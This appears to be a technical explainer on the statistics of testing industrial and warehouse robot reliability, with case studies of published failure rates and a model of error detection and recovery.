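| Wrong item shipped | $400 | One every 400 hours | 99.9996% |

Remote help makes the first two kinds cheaper in some warehouses, but it can't do much about wrong shipments, because a robot doesn't request help for an error it hasn't detected.

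## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making 20 picks in a row without a mistake. At 600 picks an hour, those 20 picks take two minutes, which is also how often the robot would fail on average in ordinary use. A short, flawless demonstration therefore doesn't show that a robot is reliable enough for a warehouse. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from only about 20 to 40 trials on a real robot.

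### The rule of three

As with a clean shift, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the error rate at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The left side is close to e^(−np) for small *p*, and e^(−3) is about 0.05, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule is familiar from drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial patient had.

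*Physical AI* gives exact upper bounds on a robot's failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. A robot that makes 50 perfect picks could therefore still have an error rate of about 6%, which at 600 operations an hour means a failure every 100 seconds on average.

A robot that fails more often than the bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests, but a supplier who tests twenty such robots can still expect about one to pass. The 95% is therefore not the probability that a robot that passed is within the bound. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

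| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 600 an hour | Time at one every 84 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 30 minutes | 7 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 5 hours | 70 hours |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | 25 hours | 350 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 50 hours | 700 hours |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 5,000 hours | 8 years |

The fourth row matches the BMW trial, in which Figure's robot made about 30,000 loads. If all of them had been correct, the trial would have been just long enough to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

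A run of *T* hours without a failure shows a mean time between failures of at least T/3, whatever the robot's speed. Figure's target was one ten-hour shift without an intervention, which would show only that the mean time between interventions is at least 3 hours 20 minutes.

A test that allows no failures also rejects some good robots. If the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 operations, a robot that fails once in 100,000 is ten times more reliable than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. If the buyer allows one failure and extends the test to about 47,400 trials, the evidence is just as strong, and this robot's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%.

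The ordinary bound of 3/n covers all failures together. A buyer who wants a separate limit for every kind of failure that didn't occur needs more trials, because the tests could have missed each kind by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a simple bound for *M* kinds, ln(M/0.05)/n at 95% confidence. With 20 kinds of failure, the bound is about 6/n, twice the ordinary one.

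### Bounds when some failures occur

If the robot fails during the test, the same reasoning gives an exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more.

Suppose a robot fails three times in 1,000 picks. The observed error rate is 0.3%, or one failure every 33 minutes at 600 picks an hour. The 95% confidence interval is 0.06% to 0.87%, or one failure every 2 hours 40 minutes to one every 11 minutes. The result is compatible with both Nomagic's 99.9% success rate and a rate of 99.2%.

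A buyer who cares only about the upper end of the interval can put the whole 5% there. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this one-sided bound as an acceptance test for control software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. For *k* failures in *n* trials, the bound is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. For the robot above, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 997) gives 0.77%.

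The more familiar "plus or minus" margin works badly for rare failures. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin for 10 trials at about 19 percentage points when the success rate is near 90%, so the interval would extend to 109%. With no failures, the usual formula gives a margin of zero. In *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a tester checks the margin after 30 trials and stops once it is small enough. An event with a 1% chance per trial has a 74% chance of not appearing in those trials, and the tester then stops with an estimate of zero because the margin is also zero.

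For failures over running time, the Poisson distribution takes the place of the binomial. If a robot needs *r* interventions in *T* hours, the 95% interval for its mean time between interventions runs

from 2T / χ²(0.975; 2r + 2) to 2T / χ²(0.025; 2r)

where χ²(q; d) is the value below which a chi-square distribution with *d* degrees of freedom has probability *q*. With four interventions in 100 hours, the average is 25 hours, and the interval runs from 200/20.48 to 200/2.18, or from about 10 to 92 hours. This assumes a constant intervention rate and a test length fixed in advance. A test that ends whenever the results look good breaks the second condition.

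### What the old US acceptance test was for

By this arithmetic, no acceptance test could confirm the MTBF on a robot's data sheet. Confirming a claim of 50,000 hours would take 150,000 robot-hours without a breakdown, or a hundred robots running around the clock for two months.

The US guideline for testing new industrial robots, ANSI's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (R15.05-3, 1992), had the more modest aim of catching "infant mortality", the early breakdowns that new or newly rebuilt machines suffer before their failure rate settles. It includes a 24-hour test that moves the robot's axes individually and a 48-hour test that moves them together. The manufacturer was to correct the early failures before shipping the robot, and buyers could repeat the tests. The Robotic Industries Association, which developed the guideline, hoped it would replace the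 many different tests that customers demanded.

Seventy-two hours without a failure would show only that the MTBF is at least 24 hours. The test is designed to catch bad cables and badly assembled joints, so this limit isn't a flaw. The guideline is expressly not a safety standard, and it excludes mobile robots and automated storage systems.

### What breaks the calculation

All of these bounds assume independent trials under the conditions of normal production. Real tests can miss both conditions by a wide margin.

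**Related trials.** Suppose one week in five brings a bad batch of cartons that causes most of a robot's failures. A one-week test has an 80% chance of missing it, whether the robot makes 3,000 picks that week or 100,000. Showing that fewer than one week in five is bad would take 14 clean weeks. Similarly, *HolidayFactory 1.0* says that when jobs follow one another without a reset, the analysis should either treat the whole run as the statistical unit or allow for links between jobs. GS and colleagues avoid the problem by starting every simulated trial from a fresh random state. This makes the statistics valid, but the test misses errors that carry over from one production cycle to the next.

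A test understates the failure rate if its items are easier than the warehouse's goods. Suppose a robot fails on one ordinary item in 1,000 and one awkward item in 50. At 600 picks an hour, it fails about every 51 minutes in a test where 5% of the items are awkward, but about every 15 minutes in a warehouse where 30% are. The tester can correct for this by measuring each group separately and weighting the results by its share of production, provided that each group gets enough trials. Ten thousand picks without a failure, spread evenly over 1,000 products, are only ten picks each, which leaves an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for any single product. Such a test could easily miss a problem with one product, like the one Cartman had with scissors.

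Staff who want a trial to go well may quietly straighten a carton or pull out a torn bag before the robot reaches it. If they prevent nine in ten failures, the measured error rate is a tenth of what it would be without their help. *Physical AI* recommends recording separately the tasks that the robot completed unaided, after a retry and with human help.

Automatic scoring removes some of the temptation but introduces errors. *Physical AI* describes AutoEval, a test station that resets and scores its own trials and ran about 850 a day with three human interventions. At that pace, 30,000 trials would take about five weeks. AutoEval's designers accepted a learned scorer once it was more than 95% accurate, which is adequate for a policy that fails a third of the time. But over 30,000 trials, a 95% accurate scorer would mislabel about 1,500, while a robot that fails once in 10,000 trials would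 fail about three times.

Strictly, a test result applies only to the software version that was tested. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy with its improved successor on the same 1,000 simulated handling tasks. The new version succeeded on 19 tasks that the old one had failed, and failed on eight that the old one had completed. It failed less often overall, but a warehouse that had tested only the old version would have had no warning of the eight new failures.

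Checking each update before release helps. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a system that retrained its own robot policy during deployment rejected one update that had failed several trials. But a handful of trials can catch only a large decline in performance. A robot with an 84-second cycle needs 700 hours of testing to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, so if it were updated monthly, it would spend nearly the whole month requalifying. Rerunning old test cases takes much less time, but it can't reveal failures in situations that nobody recorded.

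### Tests that stop early

Developers more often want to compare two policies than to measure how often either one fails, and a comparison also takes many trials. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the same method, telling 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700 trials per policy.

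Robotics has no agreed minimum amount of testing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, says that the field's reference protocol for fair testing doesn't set one. In the protocol's example, with 20 trials per policy, a policy that scores 18 percentage points lower than another still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

Checking results as they arrive and stopping when one policy is clearly ahead makes an ordinary statistical test invalid, because each check adds another chance that a policy will appear better by luck. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that sets in advance which scores justify stopping after each trial, so that the total risk of wrongly declaring a winner stays within a chosen limit. The test needed up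 to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. It assumes that trials are independent and that the maximum number is set beforehand.

Graded scores can reduce the number of trials further. A robot that grasps an object and then drops it has done better than one that never moves, but a pass-or-fail score treats them alike. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, at each pair of trials, bets part of it that the new policy will score higher than the old one. If the new policy is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop at 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. This method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. Scores must have a fixed minimum and maximum, and partial credit must reflect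 something the buyer values.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies by directing trials to the comparisons where more trials are likely to be most useful. It reports up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other rigorous methods. Simulation results can guide the order of testing. If they are wrong, the ranking takes longer but the limit on errors still holds.

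None of these savings reduces the number of trials needed to show that a good robot rarely fails. A test that allows no failures can stop at the first one, so a robot with a 1% error rate would last about ten minutes at 600 picks an hour. But a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a higher chance of completing a shorter run. A tester who accepts it sooner therefore takes more than the permitted 5% risk.

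### Looking for rare failures in simulation

Simulated trials are easier to run than real ones, but their success rate may differ. Badithela and colleagues' 2025 method corrects for the difference by running some trials both in simulation and on the real robot. The tester averages the simulated scores, then adds the average difference between real and simulated scores in the matched trials. With 60 real trials and hundreds of simulated ones, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone to get an equally precise estimate. In one set of tests, the simulated scores had almost no correlation with the real ones, and the method didn't reduce the number of real trials needed. Even with a useful simulator, the gain levels off as simulated trials are added, because they can't reduce the uncertainty about the average difference between real and simulated scores.

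Importance sampling gets more information from each trial by testing risky situations more often than they occur in production. If a risky situation makes up 1 in 1,000 production cycles but 1 in 10 test trials, each failure in it counts as a hundredth of a failure. A study by He and colleagues used this method on a simulated four-legged robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures. The tester must know how often each situation occurs in production and give every situation that can cause a failure some chance of being selected.

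Very uneven weights can also waste trials. In tests by He and colleagues, a real robot arm made 50 attempts to put a banana on a plate, but the weighted results had an effective sample size of only about 12. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

Other methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) varies object positions, lighting and camera angles to find different scenes in which a policy often but not always fails. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran 20,000 simulated picks across a wide range of conditions, then 10,000 more in conditions where success rates had been between 30% and 70%. The 30,000 runs took under 14 hours on one workstation and produced a formula for how much friction a gripper needs to hold an object of a given mass.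 A warehouse could use such results to decide which goods to keep away from the robot, but not to forecast its success rate, because Kim deliberately chose difficult conditions.

Kim also found that a learned policy with 97.65% success in one simulator failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another. All seven learned policies tested in the second simulator scored zero, while a scripted controller scored 100%. Poor reliability or a poor match between the policies and the test setup could explain the zeros equally well, and only trials on the real robot would settle the question.

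## How reliable are autonomous industrial robots now?

In one of the best-documented factory runs of 2026, a robot that used learned software failed twice in 324 operations, or about once every two and a half hours. Other robots have run for far longer, in one case for 200 hours, but the accounts give hours and totals instead of error counts. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that built or use the robots.

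### Soldering motors at Neuromeka

The South Korean robotics company Neuromeka makes electric motors at a factory in Pohang. A skilled worker used to push three power cables through holes in each motor's circuit board and solder them by hand. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that took over the job. The researchers all work for Neuromeka, so the company was testing its own robot, but it did so on a live production line with its routine quality checks.

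The gap between a cable and its hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. The motors lie on a table in random positions, the cables bend when the robot handles them, and depth cameras measure thin or shiny parts badly. Much of the work is still scripted. A task scheduler goes through the steps in order and uses pre-taught movements for the parts that don't vary. Learned controllers take over only to grip the motor the right way round, insert each cable and guide the soldering iron to the joint. Each controller needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data, but development took over a year and the cable controller went through five designs.

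The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, which required 324 insert-and-solder operations. Two failed in the same way. The cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent, and then snapped in, which made it vibrate. The vibrating cable was briefly fully inserted, so the software registered a success and ended the insertion, but the cable then settled only partway in. Both cables later came loose. An operator found them during routine checks, and each took about 47 seconds to repair.

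The robot failed twice in 310 minutes, or once every 155 minutes on average, but the 95% interval for that average runs from about 43 minutes to 21 hours. The robot could therefore average anywhere from about eleven failures per eight-hour shift to about one every three shifts. Its success rate was 99.4%, with an interval from 97.8% to 99.9%.

The 155 minutes between failures is also due in large part to the robot's slow pace of about 63 operations an hour. At 600 an hour, the same error rate would mean a failure every 16 minutes.

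Kim and colleagues call the 99.4% a pass rate on product-level tests, but it is the share of joints that passed, and one bad joint makes the whole motor defective. Both failures involved a black cable. If each motor has only one black cable, the failures were in two different motors, and 98.1% of the motors were right first time.

Neither failure stopped the robot. It stopped three times for other reasons, once because solder jammed in the feeder and twice because the operator forgot to load cables. The 5 hours 10 minutes exclude these stops, as MTBI requires, so the robot needed one intervention every 103 minutes on average. The jam took about five minutes to clear and each missing cable took 16 seconds, so the robot was still available about 98% of the time. Under the rules Weidman describes for chip factories, a forgotten cable would be a fault but not a failure of the machine, which leaves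 one stop in 310 minutes, though a production manager would probably count all three.

A worker visited the robot every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and to inspect and remove finished motors. These visits make undetected errors much less serious, because a bad joint reaches a person within 15 minutes. But they also mean the run can't show how the robot would perform unattended for a whole shift.

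The robot slowed down or paused when someone came close. Its official cycle time of 159 seconds per motor excludes these delays. Dividing the duration of the whole run by 108 motors gives 172 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. But the workers take a ten-minute break every hour, as Korean law requires, which raises their average to 169 seconds, about the same as the robot's. The main gain is that the operator can run another machine and test motors while the robot solders. Kim and colleagues project that this would raise the output of the whole production process by about 5%.

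After the run, Neuromeka changed the software so that a cable must appear fully inserted for half a second before the robot moves on. It also added detectors for other problems, such as missing cables and feeder jams. In stress tests, the detection rate was at least 96.7% for seven of the eight kinds of problem, but only 78% for failed solder joints, so a person still has to inspect the motors. The 99.4% doesn't reflect these changes.

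### Packing bags at Siemens

Siemens gave a learned policy much more of the job. At its factory in Erlangen, Germany, a team adapted π0.5, Physical Intelligence's pretrained policy, to pack accessory bags, each holding a manual and a connector cable. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag from a pile, put it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box, and press it down so the box would close flat.

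*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* describes the work in unusual detail for a project that fell short. The team first recorded about 900 demonstrations in a laboratory copy of the cell, mostly to find a method that people could repeat consistently while steering the robot. A worker would shake the bag to settle its contents, but the team gave up on this because it was hard to steer the robot through the motion and because π0.5 has no memory, so it struggles with repeated movements.

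The team then had about two weeks in the factory, where they recorded 2,535 more demonstrations, totaling around ten hours. They began with small piles of well-placed bags whose contents lay on one side, and made the conditions more realistic in each round. The policy had to succeed at least 70% of the time before they moved on to the next round. Between rounds they recorded 242 demonstrations of recovering from mistakes, such as picking up two bags at once.

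In the final tests, the robot emptied bins of 30 bags, with up to one minute per bag. An attempt counted as a success only if the bag and all its contents ended up below the top of the product. Two of these tests used fully realistic piles.

| What went wrong | Share of failed attempts | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | Small parts were hidden under the manual, or the cable's hook caught on it |
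| Several bags picked up | 23% | The policy couldn't tell where one transparent bag ended and the next began |
| Bag not fully in the box | 15% | The arm blocked the wrist camera's view, or the grasp was already poor |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | The gripper didn't reach deep enough or came in at a bad angle |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some attempts went wrong in several ways.

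The team writes that the final success rates "did not meet expectations" but doesn't give them. They can be estimated from the breakdown of failures. In one of the realistic tests, two kinds of error each appeared in 7.7% of the failures, or one in thirteen. If each test had 13 failures, the robot packed 34 of 60 bags correctly, or about 57%. Twenty-six failures in each test would also fit the percentages, but the success rate would then be 13%, which seems too low for a policy that had passed 70% in easier conditions.

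At a 57% success rate, the robot would fail on average at least once every 140 seconds of working time, since no attempt lasted longer than a minute. That is close to the Habilis-β humanoid's 137 seconds between interventions. Results might be worse in production, because in these tests someone removed the bag after every attempt, successful or not. On a real packing line, a badly placed bag would stay in the box until a person or a machine detected it.

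The Siemens team thinks poor camera views caused a large share of the failures, which better-placed cameras might prevent without any change to the policy.

The two factories aren't a fair test of whether learned software works best when used sparingly, because Neuromeka's cables sat in a holder while Siemens's bags lay in a heap. Neuromeka's own tests are better evidence, because Kim and colleagues ran 150 trials of each step with different controllers on the same hardware. Their specialised controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time, and π0.5 did worse on every step. But π0.5 had only minutes of data for each step, and a large general policy may need more to become precise. Siemens collected ten hours of data and was still disappointed, though its objects were harder to handle.

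### Picking in warehouses

Robots have been picking goods in warehouses for years, so they should be more reliable there. The research group Epoch AI interviewed roboticists and estimates that warehouse robots succeed over 99% of the time, "possibly 99.9%". Brightpick claims 99.7%, which is within that range.

Epoch AI's examples are Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, and Amazon's Vulcan, which moves goods in and out of storage shelves at close to human speed and requests help when it can't handle an item. Amazon's published success rate for stowing is 85.86%, well below the estimate.

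Part of the gap probably comes from what counts as a failure. Without counting items that Amazon's robots returned to the queue as failures, the success rate rises to 95.2%, still below 99%. If only damaged items count as failures, it is 99.8%. A roboticist who says "over 99%" may be thinking of failures that need a person, and few warehouses publish that rate. Stowing items on crowded shelves is also harder than picking them.

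Wang and colleagues found that Amazon's suction-cup robots succeeded in 92% of individual pick attempts when they mostly chose easy items. That is also below 99%, but a robot that misses can often try again. None of this refutes Epoch AI's estimate, but a buyer who has heard 99.9% should ask whether it applies to each attempt, each item or each call for help.

Plus One Robotics streamed eight hours of its parcel-handling system live in May 2026. According to Robotics & Automation News, the system made 19,784 picks at a rate of 2,488 an hour, or one every 1.45 seconds. The company wanted to give a more realistic picture than short, edited videos do, and the uncut stream does that.

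The published figures don't include the number of failed picks or calls to remote helpers. At 99% success the system would have failed 198 times in the eight hours, and at 99.9% about 20 times. The average pick time can't be used to estimate failures, since it is just an hour divided by 2,488 picks. At that rate, 19,784 picks take about 7 hours 57 minutes, so the stream may have ended slightly early, or the system may have stopped for about three minutes. Three minutes would be enough for 30 six-second calls to a remote helper.

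If all of those picks had succeeded, the stream would have been strong evidence that the error rate was below 1 in 6,000. Plus One must know how many failed.

### Figure's 200 hours of parcel sorting

Figure, whose robots loaded parts at BMW, has given the longest public demonstration. In May 2026 its humanoids began sorting small packages at its headquarters in San Jose. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes this as a test of a full warehouse shift. A robot had to find the barcode on each package and put the package on a conveyor with the barcode facing down. The robots took turns, each working for about four hours before walking off to charge.

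Figure planned to stop its humanoid robots' package-sorting demo after eight hours but kept it going. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, covered the run up to about 40 hours. The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026) gives a total of about 50 hours, and Human Progress quotes the final total.

| Running time | Packages | Average per hour |
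|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 28,000 | about 1,170 |
| 30 hours | over 38,000 | about 1,270 |
| About 50 hours | close to 60,000 | about 1,200 |
| 200 hours | nearly 250,000 | about 1,250 |

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed there was almost no downtime, and the steady pace supports this. At roughly three seconds a package, a long stop would have shown up in the totals. Odd hand gestures in the video led some viewers to suspect that people were steering the robots. Adcock denied it and said a robot lifts its left hand out of the way every time it turns for packages.

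The totals don't show how many errors the robots made. Adcock announced "zero failures" after the first day, but a TechRadar writer who watched only part of the first eight hours saw a couple of incorrectly sorted packages. Adcock must have meant something more serious by "failure" than a misplaced package, perhaps a robot that stops working. The claim for the full 200 hours is narrower still, as it covers only hardware failures.

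Adcock also told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that Figure was aiming for 90% success at turning packages over for barcode scanning. Suppose the robots had already reached 90%, and one package in five needed turning. At 1,200 packages an hour, they would leave 24 barcodes an hour facing the wrong way, or one every two and a half minutes. In an earlier hour-long video that Epoch AI reviewed, Figure claimed 95% accuracy for the same kind of work, at about a quarter of a human worker's speed. At 1,200 packages an hour, that accuracy would mean an error every minute.

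These errors matter more in some warehouses than in others. If a scanner further along sends unread packages round again, each error causes a delay of a few seconds, but if a worker has to pick them out by hand, the errors keep that worker busy all day.

If Adcock is right that the robots ran for 50 hours without an intervention, their mean time between interventions would be at least 17 hours by the rule of three. That would be an excellent result, far above the one hour that Plus One's Gomez-Terry treats as a starting point. Two hundred hours without a hardware failure show only that the mean time between failures is at least about 67 hours, so we learn little from them about the hardware's reliability.

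Jungco points out that the evidence comes from Figure's own livestream and that nobody has audited it. Figure could also choose the packages, because the demonstration was at its headquarters. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, so success at one conveyor belt is weak evidence of how well they would work in unfamiliar places.

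### Two claims of 99%

Generalist AI announced a pretrained policy called GEN-1 in April 2026. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, and folded boxes and serviced a robot vacuum cleaner more than 200 times each. These tasks reportedly ran for hours without intervention at a 99% success rate.

If "in a row" means that all 1,800 repetitions succeeded, it doesn't fit with a 99% success rate. A robot with that rate would fail about 18 times in 1,800 attempts, and its chance of no failures would be about one in 70 million. Either the robot made 1,800 consecutive attempts and failed some of them, or its success rate at packing blocks was far above 99%. In the second case, the run would show an error rate below about 0.17%. Even a perfect score in the two shorter tests would show only an error rate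 below 1.5%.

RoboHorizon reports that its robot assembles a box in 12.1 seconds, down from about 34 seconds with the previous model. At that speed and a 99% success rate, the robot would fail about once every 20 minutes. But 200 boxes would take only 40 minutes, so if the box test lasted for hours, the robot must have worked more slowly. The speed and the success rate may come from different tests.

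The phrase "without intervention" doesn't make clear what happened in the 1% of cases where the robot failed. It may have corrected its own mistakes, or it may have left a badly folded box and gone on to the next. In the second case, a customer would get two or three bad boxes from a run of 200.

Generalist AI writes that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks". According to The Robot Report, the company also says that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful in practice.

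The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Epoch AI, which reports the claim, considers it notable because the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag. Neuromeka's robot faced the same difficulty and had nearly the same success rate. Without a cycle time, though, nobody can convert CATL's 99% into a time between failures.

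### The wider field

Companies chose which cases to publicise, so these probably make the field look better than it is. Epoch AI's review of individual tasks is less flattering. It classes picking and placing mixed goods as a task in commercial production, but handling packages on a conveyor belt as only "validated in lab", based on Figure's earlier video. It finds "significant limits" even in the laboratory for connecting cables inside a computer case and inserting small objects such as keys. Physical Intelligence averaged around 52% on a set of difficult everyday challenges that included turning a key. Most robots in the review are also three to ten times slower than people.

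Kube and colleagues assessed 324 robotic foundation models, which are broadly pretrained policies that can adapt to many tasks. They drew up 149 criteria for industrial use, covering areas such as safety, reliability, precision and cost. They then used a large language model to judge, from the publication on each policy, whether the policy met each criterion.

The best of the 324 policies, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. Only 17% of the policies met even one criterion for robustness and reliability, and the average policy met 1.6% of them. By contrast, almost half met the criterion for handling several tasks. The share of industrial criteria met did not clearly rise from year to year.

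The survey measures what researchers report, so a low score doesn't mean that a robot is unreliable. A policy that ran for a month without a fault would get no credit for it if the paper didn't mention the run. Few papers report anything on reliability, and this still matters to buyers because they have little other evidence.

Kube and colleagues checked the language model against an expert on three papers, and the results don't quite support their description of its scores as a cautious lower bound. The expert found 31 fulfilled criteria and the model found 32, because it missed seven and wrongly credited eight. The wrong credits came to 1.9% of the unmet criteria, while the average policy met only 1.6% of the reliability criteria, so some of those few passes may be mistakes. The general conclusion still holds, because the best policy would meet less than a quarter of the criteria even if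 its score were doubled.

Neuromeka's controllers would probably not qualify for the survey because each does one step of one job, and Kube and colleagues include only models that can adapt to different tasks or robots. The robots with the broadest abilities are not currently the ones with the best documented reliability.

### What the published figures allow

Of these accounts, only Neuromeka's study lists each stop and its cause. Figure and Generalist claim runs without any intervention, but it is unclear what they count as an intervention. The numbers from Plus One and from Figure's earlier work at BMW are totals.

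Except for Amazon's, the tests that counted failures were also too small to show a 99.9% success rate, which takes about 3,000 operations without a failure. Neuromeka's robot would need 48 hours to complete that many at its factory pace. Plus One and Figure ran more than enough operations, but without error counts their runs can't show a 99.9% success rate either.

In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from the accounts above. The last column applies each error rate to a robot that performs 600 operations an hour, so that working slowly doesn't make a robot look more reliable.

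| Robot and task | Size of test | Success rate | Operations an hour | Time between failures | The same at 600 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromeka, soldering cables | 324 operations | 99.4% | 63 | 2 h 35 min | 16 min |
| Siemens, packing bags | 60 attempts | about 57% (estimate) | at least 60 | at most 2 min 20 s | 14 s |
| Amazon, stowing goods | 100,000 attempts | 85.9% | 261 | 1 min 38 s | 42 s |
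| Warehouse picking, from Epoch AI's interviews | — | 99% to 99.9% | — | — | 10 min to 1 h 40 min |
| Plus One, handling parcels | 19,784 picks | — | 2,488 | — | — |
| Figure, sorting packages | nearly 250,000 packages | — | about 1,250 | — | — |
| Generalist, folding boxes | over 200 boxes | 99% | 298 at the quoted speed | about 20 min, if the speed and success rate go together | 10 min |
| CATL, plugging in connectors | — | 99% | — | — | 10 min |

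## How can a robot that makes mistakes run for hours without help?

A robot can make a mistake every two minutes and need a person only about three times an hour, if it notices and corrects most of its mistakes itself. Much of the engineering behind long unattended runs reduces the share of mistakes that need a person.

With *p* as the error rate per operation, let *d* be the share of errors that the robot detects and *r* the share of detected errors that it corrects without help. If it calls a person whenever a correction fails, then

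stops per operation = pd(1 − r)

undetected errors per operation = p(1 − d)

Suppose a robot performs 600 operations an hour with *p* = 5%, *d* = 95% and *r* = 90%. It makes 30 mistakes an hour, detects 28.5 of them, and corrects all but about 2.9 of those. It doesn't notice the other 1.5.

| Mistakes detected | Detected mistakes corrected | Time between stops | Time between undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
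| 95% | 90% | 21 min | 40 min |
| 95% | 99% | 3 h 31 min | 40 min |
| 99.5% | 90% | 20 min | 6 h 40 min |
| 99.5% | 99% | 3 h 21 min | 6 h 40 min |

Better correction makes stops rarer but doesn't reduce the number of undetected errors. The robot in the second row runs for three and a half hours between stops and passes on about five faulty operations in that time, so detection is now the limiting factor. To let through only one error per eight-hour shift, it would have to detect 99.6% of its mistakes.

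Stricter detection causes more false alarms. If the robot wrongly rejects 1% of its successful operations, it raises 5.7 false alarms an hour. If each one stops it, the robot in the first row stops every 7 minutes instead of every 21. False alarms matter even more for a more reliable robot. At 99.9% success, it would raise six an hour and make only 0.6 real mistakes. Retrying after a false alarm can also cause a mistake, since a robot that wrongly concludes it has dropped an item may pick a second one.

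Corrections also take time. If the robot makes 28.5 correction attempts in every 600 operations and each takes six seconds, they add about three minutes to an hour's work. If each takes 30 seconds, the robot slows from 600 operations an hour to 485, before counting any stops.

### Recovery over a long task

*Physical AI* gives a similar model for tasks with many stages. In the notation used here, the chance of completing one stage, with one attempt at recovery, is

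1 − p + pdr

The chance of completing the whole task is the product over all the stages. (The monograph itself uses *p* for the success rate.)

| Success rate per stage | Recovery | Chance of completing 50 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | None | 36% |
| 99% | None | 61% |
| 98% | Detects 90% of errors, corrects 80% of those | 76% |

In this example, fairly modest recovery helps more than halving the error rate would. But the model combines two kinds of failure in the 0.56% of stages that still fail: 0.36% of all stages end in a detected error that the robot can't correct, and 0.2% end in an error it never detects. A person can rescue the task only if the error is detected, because otherwise nobody knows it needs rescuing.

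These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The model assumes that stages are independent and that recovery leaves no hidden damage, and it omits the time recovery takes. *Physical AI* points out that a shared calibration error, wear or contamination would break the assumptions.

### Checking that an operation worked

A closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot is holding anything, so the robot needs to measure the result. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system for factory robots that detects failures from simple physical signals. A gripper width beyond its limit during a pick indicates a slip. Too much force while placing a part indicates a collision, and too much torque during an insertion, or a stalled motor, indicates a jam.

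Brightpick puts touch sensors in its grippers and checks the grasp throughout the movement. The robot can tighten a loose grip before it loses the item, and it can detect if the item falls too early.

The right check depends on what the robot is doing. In an example from *Physical AI*, resistance is normal while a robot tightens a cap but may indicate a fault if it comes before the threads engage. A fixed limit on resistance would either stop good work or miss the fault. A second sensor helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors, because estimates based on the same bad calibration can agree and all be wrong.

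A robot can also check its work too early or too late. Neuromeka's soldering robot accepted two cables that were fully inserted for only a moment, and an alarm might sound only after a glass vial has broken. *Physical AI* therefore recommends reporting how long the robot takes to respond, along with missed failures and false stops per scheduled hour.

### Retrying without repeating the mistake

Brightpick reports that its robots succeed on over 98% of first attempts and over 99.7% after a retry. If these figures are exact, retries fix 85% of the misses and, at 600 picks an hour, raise the time between unresolved picks from 5 minutes to 33. A small neural network on the robot chooses the first grasp quickly. If that grasp fails, a vision-language-action model about a hundred times larger, running on a server in the warehouse, chooses the second. Using the slower model for 2% of picks adds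 little time, and it may avoid the repeated bad grasps that Sanders and colleagues found.

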